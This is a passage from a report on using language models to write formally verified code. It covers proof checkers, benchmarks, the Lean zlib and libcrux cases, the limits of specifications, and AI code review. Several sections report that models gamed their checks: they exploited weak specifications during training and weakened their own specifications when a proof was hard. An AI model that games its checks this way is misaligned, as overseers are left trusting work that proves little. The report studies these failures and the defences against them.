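How the proposer writes the code also affects whether a proof is found. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, compare two functions that find the largest number in a list and always return the same answer. One works through the list recursively, and its proof follows the same steps. The other keeps a running maximum, and its proof needs a more general statement about every possible starting value, which does not appear in the specification. Li and colleagues therefore have the model plan the program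 and the proof together before it writes either. They also warn against choosing code only because it is easy to prove correct. For example, searching a sorted list from beginning to end is much easier to verify than binary search but much slower.

### Guessing loop invariants

If the checker is sound, a wrong proposal only wastes time, so the proposer can safely guess. The clearest examples come from loop invariants, which are facts that stay true however many times a loop repeats. A useful invariant meets three conditions: it holds before the first pass, each pass preserves it, and when the loop ends, it implies what the programmer wants to prove. No algorithm can always find such an invariant.

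Suppose a loop starts with $x = 3$ and adds 7 on every pass, and we want to prove that $x$ is never 700. A model might make one of these suggestions:

- "$x$ is odd" is false, because the first pass makes $x$ 10.
- "$x$ is positive" is true, but doesn't rule out 700.
- "$x$ leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" is true, and it settles the question, because 700 leaves remainder 0.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing verifier to check whether each such suggestion is true of the program and whether the claim follows from it. If both hold, the claim is true. If the claim fails even when the suggestion is assumed, it is false, because an assumption can only remove possible runs of the program. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". Wei and colleagues prove that the conclusive answers are always correct if the underlying verifier is sound, so the language model can slow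 the system down but can't make it give a wrong answer.

GPT-5.2 suggested an invariant that the verifier could confirm for 710 of 866 programs, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did so for 342. The practical gain was mostly speed. With a 60-second limit, GPT-5.2's suggestions helped the verifier solve 21 programs that it couldn't solve alone, but with a 500-second limit they helped it solve only one more.

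*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes VerIbMC, which calls on a language model only when simpler methods fail. It first runs the verifier on the program as it stands, then tries simple comparisons between variables and constants. If neither works, it asks the model for a guess and returns the verifier's findings after each failed attempt. If the attempts run out, it reports "unknown". Its best configuration solved 431 of 499 problems with an openly available model on a single local machine, so a company could use it without sending its code to anyone else.

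### Propose, Solve, Verify

A sound checker is also an appealing source of training rewards, because the model gets no reward for a program that violates the specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus this way in a training loop. Its "proposer" is a model that writes specifications, and a separate "solver" writes the code and the proof hints. The solver is what this report calls the proposer.

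Each round works as follows:

1. The solver makes several attempts at every specification in the collection.
2. Verus checks the attempts.
3. The solver trains on the attempts that passed, with at most one per specification.
4. The specification writer sees which problems were easy, hard or impossible for the solver, and writes new ones at a chosen level of difficulty.

The solver never receives a penalty for a rejected attempt. Verus is sound but incomplete, so some rejected programs are correct, and a penalty would teach the solver to avoid them.

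With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of 78 held-out tasks solved on the first attempt to 25.3 percent. The same kind of training without newly written specifications reached 11.0 percent.

The reward is only as good as the specification. Wilf and colleagues' example specification for sorting requires only ordered output, so our duplicate-dropping function would satisfy it. The unit tests they print beside it, as an example of the weaker method, include a list with a repeated number and would catch the fault. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) reports that training raised his models' success rate on Dafny tasks from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but he then found that they were exploiting weak specifications. After he removed the vulnerable tasks, a new round of training raised the rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

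### De Moura's case for proof

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that testing provides confidence, while proof provides a guarantee. A sufficiently adversarial system can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, but a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. Tan's models show that the guarantee holds only relative to the specification.

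The labour of writing proofs has always held back formal verification, and de Moura expects AI to remove that obstacle. Engineers would then spend their time specifying what programs should do. Writing a specification can be easier than it sounds, because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one, as in the 2006 sketching system.

He also says the verifier should have a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit in full. The verifier should be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI, since a company that sold both would have a conflict of interest. It should also show the AI what remains to be proved after each step. He criticises solvers that return only a pass or a fail, since an AI can learn little from that.

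De Moura's argument favours his own system, but a small experiment by other researchers supports the point about feedback. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design. Using Rocq, the agent wrote and proved the program's core in 1,859 lines within 30 minutes, but using Dafny it had not finished verifying after the same time. Fang and Xiong ran the agent only once with each tool, but they think that Rocq's display of the unproved goals helped it repair its proofs, while Dafny's solver just timed out.

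### The zlib library and the trusted base

De Moura's main example is zlib, a compression library that a great many programs use. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. The AI wrote a readable version of the library, ran the original test suite on it, and then proved theorems about it. The most important one says that compressing any data $d$ at any compression level $\ell$ and then decompressing it gives back the original:

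$$|d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

The AI chose the limit of $2^{30}$ bytes, or one gigabyte, because it needed some bound to complete its proof and this one was large enough. Compression itself doesn't require the limit. A later version, shown in a June 2026 talk from the Lean project, lets the caller choose the maximum size. The theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, so the tests still matter as evidence that the code produces the zlib format.

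*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt in April 2026 to find bugs in the library. He removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had been proved correct, then gave the rest to a Claude agent with bug-hunting tools. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they led to the discovery of two bugs elsewhere.

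One bug was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code accepted an archive's stated content size without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes of memory. If $n$ was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far past the end of a 23-byte block, which is the kind of fault attackers look for. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date.

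The runtime is part of the trusted base, the set of components we have to assume work correctly. The theorem about zlib describes Lean functions as mathematical objects, so we can apply it to the running program only if the compiler, runtime, operating system and processor carry out those functions faithfully. The kernel is also part of the trusted base, since a faulty kernel might accept an invalid proof. Programmers have written several independent Lean kernels in different languages, and checking a proof with more than one makes such a mistake less likely to go unnoticed. But a second kernel can't find a fault in the runtime, because the kernel checks the proof and doesn't run the program.

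The archive reader was a simpler case because it was unverified code in the same package as verified code. Users can easily miss the boundary between the two. Fang and Xiong stated it explicitly for their interpreter. They verified its core, assumed that the tool that turned the Rocq code into C++ works correctly, and only tested the surrounding C++ code.

### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026 this boundary became the subject of a public dispute over libcrux, a Rust cryptography library. Its maker, Cryspen, has proved parts of it correct with the verification system F\*. In late 2025 the library had turned out to give wrong results on certain platforms. Symbolic Software, in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), then reported further faults in Cryspen's code and asked whether people who verify software habitually promise too much.

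Bhargavan (2026) answered for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that verified libraries do have bugs, but that these appear in the unverified parts. One recent bug was in a substitute for a processor-specific instruction, and another was in an unverified wrapper around older code. Nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He pointed to HACL\*, an earlier library he had worked on. In nine years, its developers had twice found mistakes in the specifications, and users had more often found mistakes in the small amount of C code around the verified part. He concluded that verified libraries need testing and manual review as much as any others.

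Symbolic Software took up the claim about verified code on the same day. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* lists three errors:

- The specification for decompressing numbers used the wrong rounding constant, so that zero could decompress to 832.
- The specification for encryption left out a required mathematical step.
- A lemma stated that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4095, fit in a single bit.

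A proof checker should have rejected the lemma at once. According to Symbolic Software, the project's default settings made F\* accept the proofs in that file without checking them, although Cryspen's documentation listed the file as fully verified. In the other two cases, the program was right and the specification was wrong. Trying to prove that the two agreed would have exposed the mismatch, but the settings skipped that proof as well.

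None of these three errors made the library compute a wrong result, so Bhargavan's statement holds if "verified code" means the code that runs. The critics' point is still serious, because an unchecked proof is no evidence. The two sides also contradict each other about a fact. Bhargavan says that Cryspen re-verifies all the code before merging any change, but Symbolic Software says it searched the whole repository and found no automatic process that ever turns on the checks for the slow files. Symbolic Software's claim is specific and the code is public, so others can test it.

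Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, which fits Bhargavan's account, and four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but says that projects differ greatly in how well they document what they have proved and in whether they run the proofs automatically.

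A loop can guard against skipped proofs with a strict acceptance rule. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) let their agents fill in the proof and change nothing else. Their system compares the theorem with the original byte by byte and rejects any proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, which rules out `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It then rechecks every accepted proof from scratch in a clean copy of the project.

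### How often models succeed

Success rates at writing proofs have risen rapidly and depend heavily on what the model is allowed to do. The 2025 vericoding benchmark combined Verina with several other collections, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives the benchmark's original results. VeriContest has 1,007 competition problems in Rust. *Vero* (2026) requires whole code repositories with proofs, while *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) covers ten short Python programs.

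| Tasks | Model | Date | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | At least one of nine models | 2025 | 25.4% | *Agent-Guided Tree Search* |
| Verina | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 15.3% | Amrollahi and colleagues |
| Verina | GPT-5.1 | 2026 | 18.5% | Amrollahi and colleagues |
| Verina | Claude Opus 4.7, as an agent | August 2026 | 68.8%, or 74.6% with joint planning | Li and colleagues |
| Vericoding (pilot set) | One model, with two ways of organising the search | May 2026 | 46.2% and 69.2% | Tan |
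| TrustedCode | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2026 | 9 of 10 | Danial and Khan |
| VeriContest, proof only | GPT-5.5, one attempt in Verus | May 2026 | 13.95% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| VeriContest, proof only | Claude Opus 5.5, as an agent in Lean | October 2026 | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| Vero | Best configuration | August 2026 | 27 of 43 | *Vero* |

The jump on Verina from 15 to 69 percent can't be due only to the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Amrollahi and colleagues used fixed prompts and short answers, while Li and colleagues gave the model an agent's tools, including live feedback from Lean. Tan's two figures come from the same model, so they differ entirely because of how he organised the search.

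The two VeriContest results are not directly comparable either. GPT-5.5 had to produce a Verus proof in a single answer, while Claude Opus 5.5 had up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem, with unlimited Lean runs between checks. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model has probably improved a lot as well. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran it under the benchmark's own Verus rules on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it failed on only one. They work for the company that makes the tool they were reporting on.

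Newer small models can do this work too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort proved all ten for about 50 cents per theorem. In a second run over the whole benchmark, a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, tried every theorem first and proved 1,146 of the 1,325. Claude Opus 5.5 proved the rest, and the recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643.

The result covers only part of what a loop has to do, because the agents received both the program and an expert's specification, and the programs were short. Serbanuta and colleagues also had to translate the Rust code into Lean, which adds the translator to the trusted base. This part of the guarantee rests on testing. They ran the translated versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement with the originals.

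Larger projects remain hard. The best agent in *Vero* proved more than 80 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories, and ten were not completed by any configuration. The agents had trouble finding invariants shared by several parts of a program, building up reusable lemmas, and keeping the whole repository consistent.

Claude Sonnet 4 failed on only one program in Danial and Khan's study, a bubble sort function. The model referred to a library that doesn't exist, then wrote a complicated definition, and the solver was still timing out after ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably succeed. Danial and Khan also noticed that the model, which wrote its own specifications, switched to the simplest ones when a proof became difficult, so some of its nine successes may prove little.

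### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program, so if a developer changes the code, the old proof may no longer apply, even if the new code is correct. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts" for this reason. Developers also have a lot to maintain. Tan gives typical ratios of 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code, and HACL\* has 245,000 lines of verified F\* for 135,000 lines of generated code.

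De Moura, who also created the widely used solver Z3, says that proofs that depend on an automatic solver often fail after the solver is updated or a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. A loop would then reject correct code that it had previously accepted. Proofs written out in full are less likely to fail this way, though they too need repair when the program changes.

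Checking proofs can be slow, which tempts developers to skip it. According to Symbolic Software, the libcrux file with the false lemma was on a list of "slow modules" whose proofs the default settings left unchecked. A project that uses proofs to decide what to merge has to run even the slow checks on every change.

AI reduces the labour of formal proof more than the computing. According to the Lean project's talk, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but people still had to come up with new proof strategies. For small functions, repairing old proofs may soon be unnecessary, because an agent can prove the new version from scratch for around a dollar.

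## The gap between a specification and what was wanted

When an agent can prove a small function correct for about a dollar, the harder job is deciding what it should prove. Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Does the code meet the specification?
- Does the specification describe what its author meant?
- Was what the author meant a good thing to build?

A proof checker can confirm only that code meets its specification. If a hospital asks for a function that sorts its waiting list by a priority score, a proof can show that the output is in order of score, but not that the hospital wanted the highest scores first or that the score treats patients fairly. De Moura notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values as well as logic. Publishing a formal specification doesn't settle whose values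 should count, but it gives people a precise statement to debate.

### Three specifications of sorting

The second question already causes trouble for a task as simple as sorting. The table shows what three possible specifications do with four functions:

| Function | Output is ordered | Ordered, with the same set of elements | Ordered permutation of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects |
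| `sorted(set(xs))` | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `sorted(xs)` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Tries every arrangement until one is in order | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The empty list passes the first specification because it has no two elements in the wrong order. The same mistake appears in *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers should tell an AI system what to build. Its property-based test for sorting checks only the order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. The example specification in *Propose, Solve, Verify* had the same gap.

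The third specification rejects both faulty functions but accepts the last one in the table, which is too slow to be useful. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so a computer that tried a billion per second could need 77 years. The specification also sets no limit on memory, and it allows the function to overwrite the caller's list or send a copy of it to a stranger. If the function sorts exam records by mark, the specification allows students with equal marks to appear in any order, which may matter.

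A program's running time can affect its security. De Moura gives the example of a cryptographic library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key, so an attacker can learn something about the key by timing it. The library would still pass every test of its output. A proof would catch the fault, but only if the specification required constant running time.

### What a round-trip theorem leaves out

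The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib is that decompressing compressed data returns the original data. This also holds for a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged. wal.sh's *Lean 4 Codec Proofs* includes this pair as a small exercise, with a valid proof of the same property.

The obvious repair is to require that the compressed file be shorter, but no compressor can meet that requirement for every file. There are $2^n$ possible files of $n$ bits, and the number of shorter ones is only

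$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$$

No compression program can meet a specification that requires it to shorten every file and recover each one exactly. If every file became shorter, two different files would have to compress to the same result, and no function could recover both. Users want the files they actually have to become much shorter, and whether that happens depends on those files as well as on the program.

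Users also want output that existing software can read. The Lean project has proved separate round trips for DEFLATE, the compression method at the core of zlib, and for the gzip file format, but functions that change nothing would also satisfy these. Its proofs also cover Huffman coding (which gives frequent symbols shorter codes) and the CRC32 checksum, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. These are parts of the real format, so theorems about them rule out more than a round trip can, but the project still relies on its test suite for evidence of compatibility with the C library.

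Even a proof that a program follows the DEFLATE standard would depend on somebody's reading of the standard. Senjak (2018) found the standard hard to read and wrote a mathematical specification of it in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). He couldn't prove his specification right because he had nothing more formal to compare it with, so he tested it on a standard collection of files. Nayuki built a decompressor from the written standard alone and reports in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* that it leaves some cases open. Two careful people could fill these in differently, and each could then prove a program correct against their own reading.

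### Four properties of a decoding table

A specification can require much more than a round trip. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder uses a table of numbered states. Each state stands for one symbol and holds the number of bits to read next and a baseline to add to the value of those bits. The sum is the number of the next state.

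The programmer had language models prove that whenever the function that builds this table returns one, four things are true:

1. The table has the right number of states.
2. Each symbol has as many states as its probability calls for.
3. Reading the stated number of bits and adding the baseline always gives a valid state.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

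In a small table with 16 states, for example, the symbol B has five states. Three read two bits and lead to states 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. The other two read one bit and lead to states 0–1 and 2–3. Together they reach all 16 states without overlap, as the fourth property requires. Several models could produce the proof in about 20 minutes, though they had to rewrite some of the programmer's code to make it easier to reason about.

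These properties would be hard to establish by testing, but they don't determine the table. If we swap the entries for state 0, which stands for A, and state 3, which stands for D, all four properties remain true, because none of them depends on where in the table an entry sits. The decoder would then read A where the file encodes D. A function that never returns a table also satisfies the theorem, since the theorem applies only when the function returns one. The Zstandard standard includes three sample tables, which the programmer used as unit tests, and these would expose both faults.

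### Whether specifications are easier to trust than code

De Moura's case for formal proof assumes that a specification is easier to trust than the code. A specification is usually shorter, states its requirements explicitly, and can be audited by anyone. If even that is too hard, a simple program can serve as the specification for a complicated one. In a small demonstration in *Lean*, De Moura (2026) wrote six lines that apply a function to every element of a tree, then asked an AI for a version that would not run out of stack space on deep trees, with a proof that the two always agree. The AI returned 70 lines, which he didn't need to check himself because Lean had checked them.

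A specification is most likely to be shorter than the program when the task has a neat definition. The Lean model of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, is about a tenth the size of the Rust code that customers run. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy application, a formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. It gives no measurements, but the point is plausible. An online shop's rules for discounts, returns and taxes have no short mathematical summary, so a full specification would have to include them all.

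An explicit specification helps only with the behavior it describes. The archive reader in the Lean zlib project crashed on a malicious file because nobody had specified how it should treat one, and a reader would have found nothing wrong with the existing theorems. De Moura argues that proving also exposes hidden assumptions, because a false one leaves a step that nobody can prove. This works only when the code and the specification disagree, since a mistake they share doesn't block the proof.

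Even a short theorem can be hard to audit, because its meaning depends on every definition it uses. The second property of the Zstandard table refers to a function named `probCells`, which converts a probability into a number of states. If `probCells` is wrong, the theorem can be true even though the table is wrong. Specialists miss such errors too. Rabia is a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on a decision. When researchers moved a proof about it into a new tool, they found a mismatch in an invariant that no one had noticed while the work was split between two older tools.

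A simple program can be a poor specification because any bug in it becomes part of the definition of correctness. An AI that has to match `sorted(set(xs))`, for example, must also drop duplicates. A simple program can also be too strict. As Senjak points out, there are many valid ways to compress the same data, and requiring a new compressor to match an old one bit for bit would rule out any improvement in compression. The method works well for decompression, since a valid file should decompress to only one result.

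Cedar's developers prove theorems about a simple model of Cedar, then compare the model with the Rust code on about 100 million random inputs every night. They release a new version only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date. Random testing can miss inputs on which the model and the code differ, so theorems proved about the model may not hold for the code. But the model is much smaller than the Rust code, which makes it easier for people to read and think about.

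### Specifications written by AI

If writing specifications is the remaining work, AI could do that too. *VERINA* (2025), which introduced the Lean benchmark from the previous section, includes this as a separate task. The model receives an English description and the function's signature, sometimes with the code, and has to write a precondition and a postcondition.

To grade the result, the benchmark compares it with a reference specification. Let $\phi$ be the set of programs that the reference accepts and $\hat{\phi}$ the set that the model's version accepts. The model's version is sound if $\hat{\phi} \subseteq \phi$, so that it accepts only correct programs, and complete if $\phi \subseteq \hat{\phi}$, so that it accepts all of them. (These are properties of a specification, whereas soundness and completeness elsewhere describe a verifier.)

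For sorting, the postcondition "the output is ordered" is complete but not sound. Requiring the output to be a permutation of the input in strictly increasing order is sound but not complete, since no program can meet it for [2,2,1]. Preconditions matter just as much, and the benchmark scores them separately. If a model writes the right postcondition but adds the precondition that the list contains no repeats, `sorted(set(xs))` meets the specification even though it drops repeated elements.

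This kind of grading needs a reference, which a loop working on a new task doesn't have. References can also be wrong. According to de Moura, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle found bugs in benchmark specifications while trying to prove programs correct.

An earlier system, *Clover* (2023), tried to do without a reference. It checks whether a function's code, formal annotations and docstring (a comment in plain English) agree, comparing each pair in both directions. It uses Dafny to look for a proof that the code satisfies the annotations. In the opposite direction, a language model writes new code from the annotations alone. If the new code behaves like the original, *Clover* considers the annotations complete. This test is meant to catch annotations that are true but nearly empty. Similar reconstructions compare the docstring with the code and the annotations.

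Suppose the code is `sorted(set(xs))` and the annotation requires ordered output with the same set of elements as the input. Dafny would accept this code. But a model that writes new code from the annotation may well produce an ordinary sorting function, which returns [1,2,2] for [2,2,1] where the original returns [1,2], so the check fails, as it should.

The same habit can also hide a weak annotation. Given correct code and the annotation "the output is ordered", a model may recognise the task as sorting and write the full function from memory. The check then passes, although the annotation does not fully specify sorting. And if all three descriptions share one misunderstanding, they agree with each other, so *Clover* finds no inconsistency.

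In *Position*, Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) accept that specifications from a language model may not match what the developer meant, and propose showing them to the developer in plain language for approval. Their prototype does much less than full verification, filling in four templates for common TypeScript errors. One template requires code to handle every possible status of an order. In their toy example, it caught a display that ignored shipped orders and a process that never carried out cancellations.

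Approving a specification in plain language is also risky, because the developer approves only an English description of the formula that the verifier enforces. "The result contains the same elements, in order" fairly describes both the correct specification for sorting and one that lets the function drop duplicates. Concrete cases would make the difference clearer. A developer who sees that the specification accepts [1,2] as a result for [2,2,1] would easily notice the mistake.

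### When the proposer writes the specification

A sound verifier protects against bad code because a proposer can't talk it into accepting a false proof. Much of that protection disappears if the proposer also chooses what to prove. In the notation above, a candidate $c$ is right if $c \in \phi$, and the argument for trusting an accepted candidate has two steps:

$$c \in \hat{\phi} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{\phi} \subseteq \phi \quad \Rightarrow \quad c \in \phi$$

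The proof checker establishes that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification describes what was wanted. If only the proposer has looked at the specification, the loop has no independent evidence that it does. In the extreme case, the proposer writes a specification that every program satisfies, so any code passes.

The proposer doesn't have to intend this. When a proof fails, it can repair the code, look for a better proof, or weaken the specification, which is often easiest. Each retry gives it another chance to weaken the specification, and the checker treats the resulting proof like any other. Claude Sonnet 4 weakened the specification in Danial and Khan's study, and GPT-4 did something similar when it added preconditions to its path-joining function. Even when no proof fails, a proposer that misreads the task will probably write the same misreading into both the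 code and the specification.

De Moura says a formal specification defends against a compromised AI because it defines correctness independently of the system that wrote the code. But in the workflow he describes for zlib, a designer names a property and the AI turns it into a formal statement. The definition is therefore independent only if someone other than the AI checks that statement.

A loop can reduce the problem by freezing the specification before the proposer starts on the code and rejecting any later change to it, as Serbanuta and colleagues did for VeriContest. It can also test the specification. For sorting, given the input [2,2,1], the specification should accept [1,2,2] and reject both [1,2] and the empty list. These three cases would rule out both of the weaker specifications in the table. Someone other than the proposer needs to write the test cases, and they cover only the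 mistakes that person thought of.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Sorting and compression have the advantage that everything the specification mentions is inside the computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed to extend the method to the effects of AI systems on the world outside. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof can also be of a probability. In simplified notation, for a system $\pi$, a world model $W$ and a set $S$ of acceptable outcomes, the verifier would show that

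$$\Pr_W(\text{outcome of } \pi \in S) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

A conventional proof for an insulin pump could show that its software calculates the dose by the right formula. A wider proof would show that the patient's blood sugar stays within safe limits, which also requires a model of how the body responds to insulin. If that model is wrong, the patient could be harmed even if the proof is valid.

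Andrew Dickson objected to such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that a proof concerns a model, so it can't give a strong guarantee about the physical world. The most serious threats, such as an engineered pathogen, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model would need accurate, current measurements of the situation it applies to. He also doubted that progress in AI would remove these obstacles in time to help.

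The first objection applies even to software, because proofs about software assume a model of the machine. Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Its mathematical guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and an attack by the researcher Ilya Mironov used the rounding to break the guarantee. Amazon's engineers face a similar problem with a compiler they want to verify for the company's Trainium chips. According to de Moura, the description of the chip's instructions changes several times a week, so a proof may no longer apply a week later.

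Supporters can reply that a world model can account for its own uncertainty, as Dalrymple and colleagues want, instead of predicting everything. A model of the pump could then cover a wide range of possible responses to insulin rather than a single one. Engineers already build bridges this way, with safety margins for what they can't calculate. The reply is convincing for narrow devices with well-understood physics, but much weaker for a general AI system that talks to millions of people, because a range wide enough to include everything they might do would probably be too wide for anyone to prove anything useful.

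In *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, instead suggests not deploying the most powerful neural networks at all. People would use them to discover algorithms and write these as ordinary programs with proofs, then run only the programs. He says that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method down, then verify it, rather than put him at the controls.

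This replaces a neural network that nobody can fully analyse with a program that can be formally verified. It still needs a world model, because a proof that the rocket arrives depends on assumptions about the engines and the atmosphere. It also relies on Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of their knowledge as verified code. His evidence so far comes from programming tasks for which people had already written the specification. In 2025, AI produced verified code for 82 percent of these tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean, though newer systems probably do better.

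Tegmark and the Lean developers are now applying the method to a large piece of real software. Signal Shot, a joint project of the messaging service Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit behind Lean, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. Lean (2026), a talk from June, calls it a "moonshot" and says that verifying something as large as Signal would have been too slow with earlier proof tools. Private messaging software suits Dalrymple's framework because much of the world model it needs consists of assumptions about what an attacker can see and calculate, which cryptographers have studied for decades. A finished proof would still not protect someone whose phone has spyware on it, unless those assumptions covered an attacker with access to the phone.

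## AI and human reviewers as the verifier

Most software changes have no formal specification, and their tests cover only part of what people want from the code, so a reviewer has to read and judge each change. The reviewer can be a person or an AI, meaning a language model that reads the code and sometimes runs it. Unlike a test suite or proof checker, either can compare the code with what its author seems to have intended. For example, a reviewer who sees `return sorted(set(xs))` in a function called `sort` can object that it drops duplicates, even if no test or specification mentions them.

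Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, gives the usual reason for expecting review to work in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a large codebase, but if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can judge much more easily whether it is real. He calls the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Spelled out for code, the argument needs four premises:

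1. A wrong change has a fault that a short piece of evidence can show.
2. Finding the fault costs less than writing the right change.
3. A reviewer can find it without the author's full skill.
4. The reviewer doesn't share the author's blind spots.

### Evidence of a fault

For the faulty sorting function, the input [2,2,1] is all the evidence anyone needs. In general, the claim that a candidate $c$ is wrong has a different form from the claim that it is right:

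$$\text{wrong:} \;\; \exists x: \; \neg Post(x, c(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{right:} \;\; \forall x: \; Post(x, c(x))$$

A reviewer can show that code is wrong with one counterexample, but showing that it is correct means accounting for every input. If a loop repairs each fault the reviewer reports until the reviewer finds no more, the final code may still contain faults that this reviewer cannot find.

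Sceptics add that checking is not generally easier than writing. They think people believe it is because of puzzles such as sudoku, whose solutions happen to be easy to check. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops. Multiplying two large primes is also easy, but confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard if you don't know them.

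A reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If the reviewer can't tell whether a program stops, it can send the program back and ask for one that obviously does. Similarly, someone who multiplies primes can supply them along with the product, so the reviewer doesn't have to factor it. Necula and Lee's kernel required the code's supplier to attach a proof. Many websites have users format their comments in a simple notation instead of raw HTML, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. This approach causes more false rejections, since the reviewer also sends back correct code that is merely hard to follow.

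This reply is weaker when the programmer wants to hide something and looks for code that seems obviously fine but isn't. Supporters answer that people recognise even a well-hidden fault once somebody points it out. They cite the underhanded C competition, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and say that laypeople can quickly see the tricks after an explanation. Sceptics respond that we would mostly fail to notice faults that nobody can recognise, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist.

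Some faults take a long time to confirm. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's AI code reviewer, Maja Trębacz says that she several times thought one of its comments on her own old code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that it was right. OpenAI also hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the comments, and they found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Checking a comment was presumably still easier than finding the fault unaided, but it could take an hour.

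Some faults can't be shown with a short piece of evidence. For example, code can give the right results and still be needlessly hard to change. The maintainers in METR's study gave this as one reason for rejecting patches that passed the tests.

### The cost of finding a fault

Checking work is much easier than doing it for some tasks, but not for others. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly check that it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing your own. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

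Code review can resemble any of these cases. Even in the Instagram example, whether a layperson can check that the site works depends on what "works" means, because they can see that photos load but not whether strangers can read private messages.

Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing a good test suite. Writing the suite takes work, but that work is spread over all the candidates the suite will ever check, whereas a reviewer who reads each change afresh has to do all the work every time.

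*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) measured how well a model can judge code by reading alone. The study gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of patches for the same bug and asked whether both would get the same test results. The model could explore the repository and read the tests, but it couldn't run the code or the tests.

Two patches for the web framework Django were supposed to print the last two digits of a year before 1000. The first used `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the second used `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. For the year 476, both appear to give 76, but the first patch crashes because the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number. A reviewer who assumes that `format` is Python's built-in function won't look for the one line in the file that shows otherwise.

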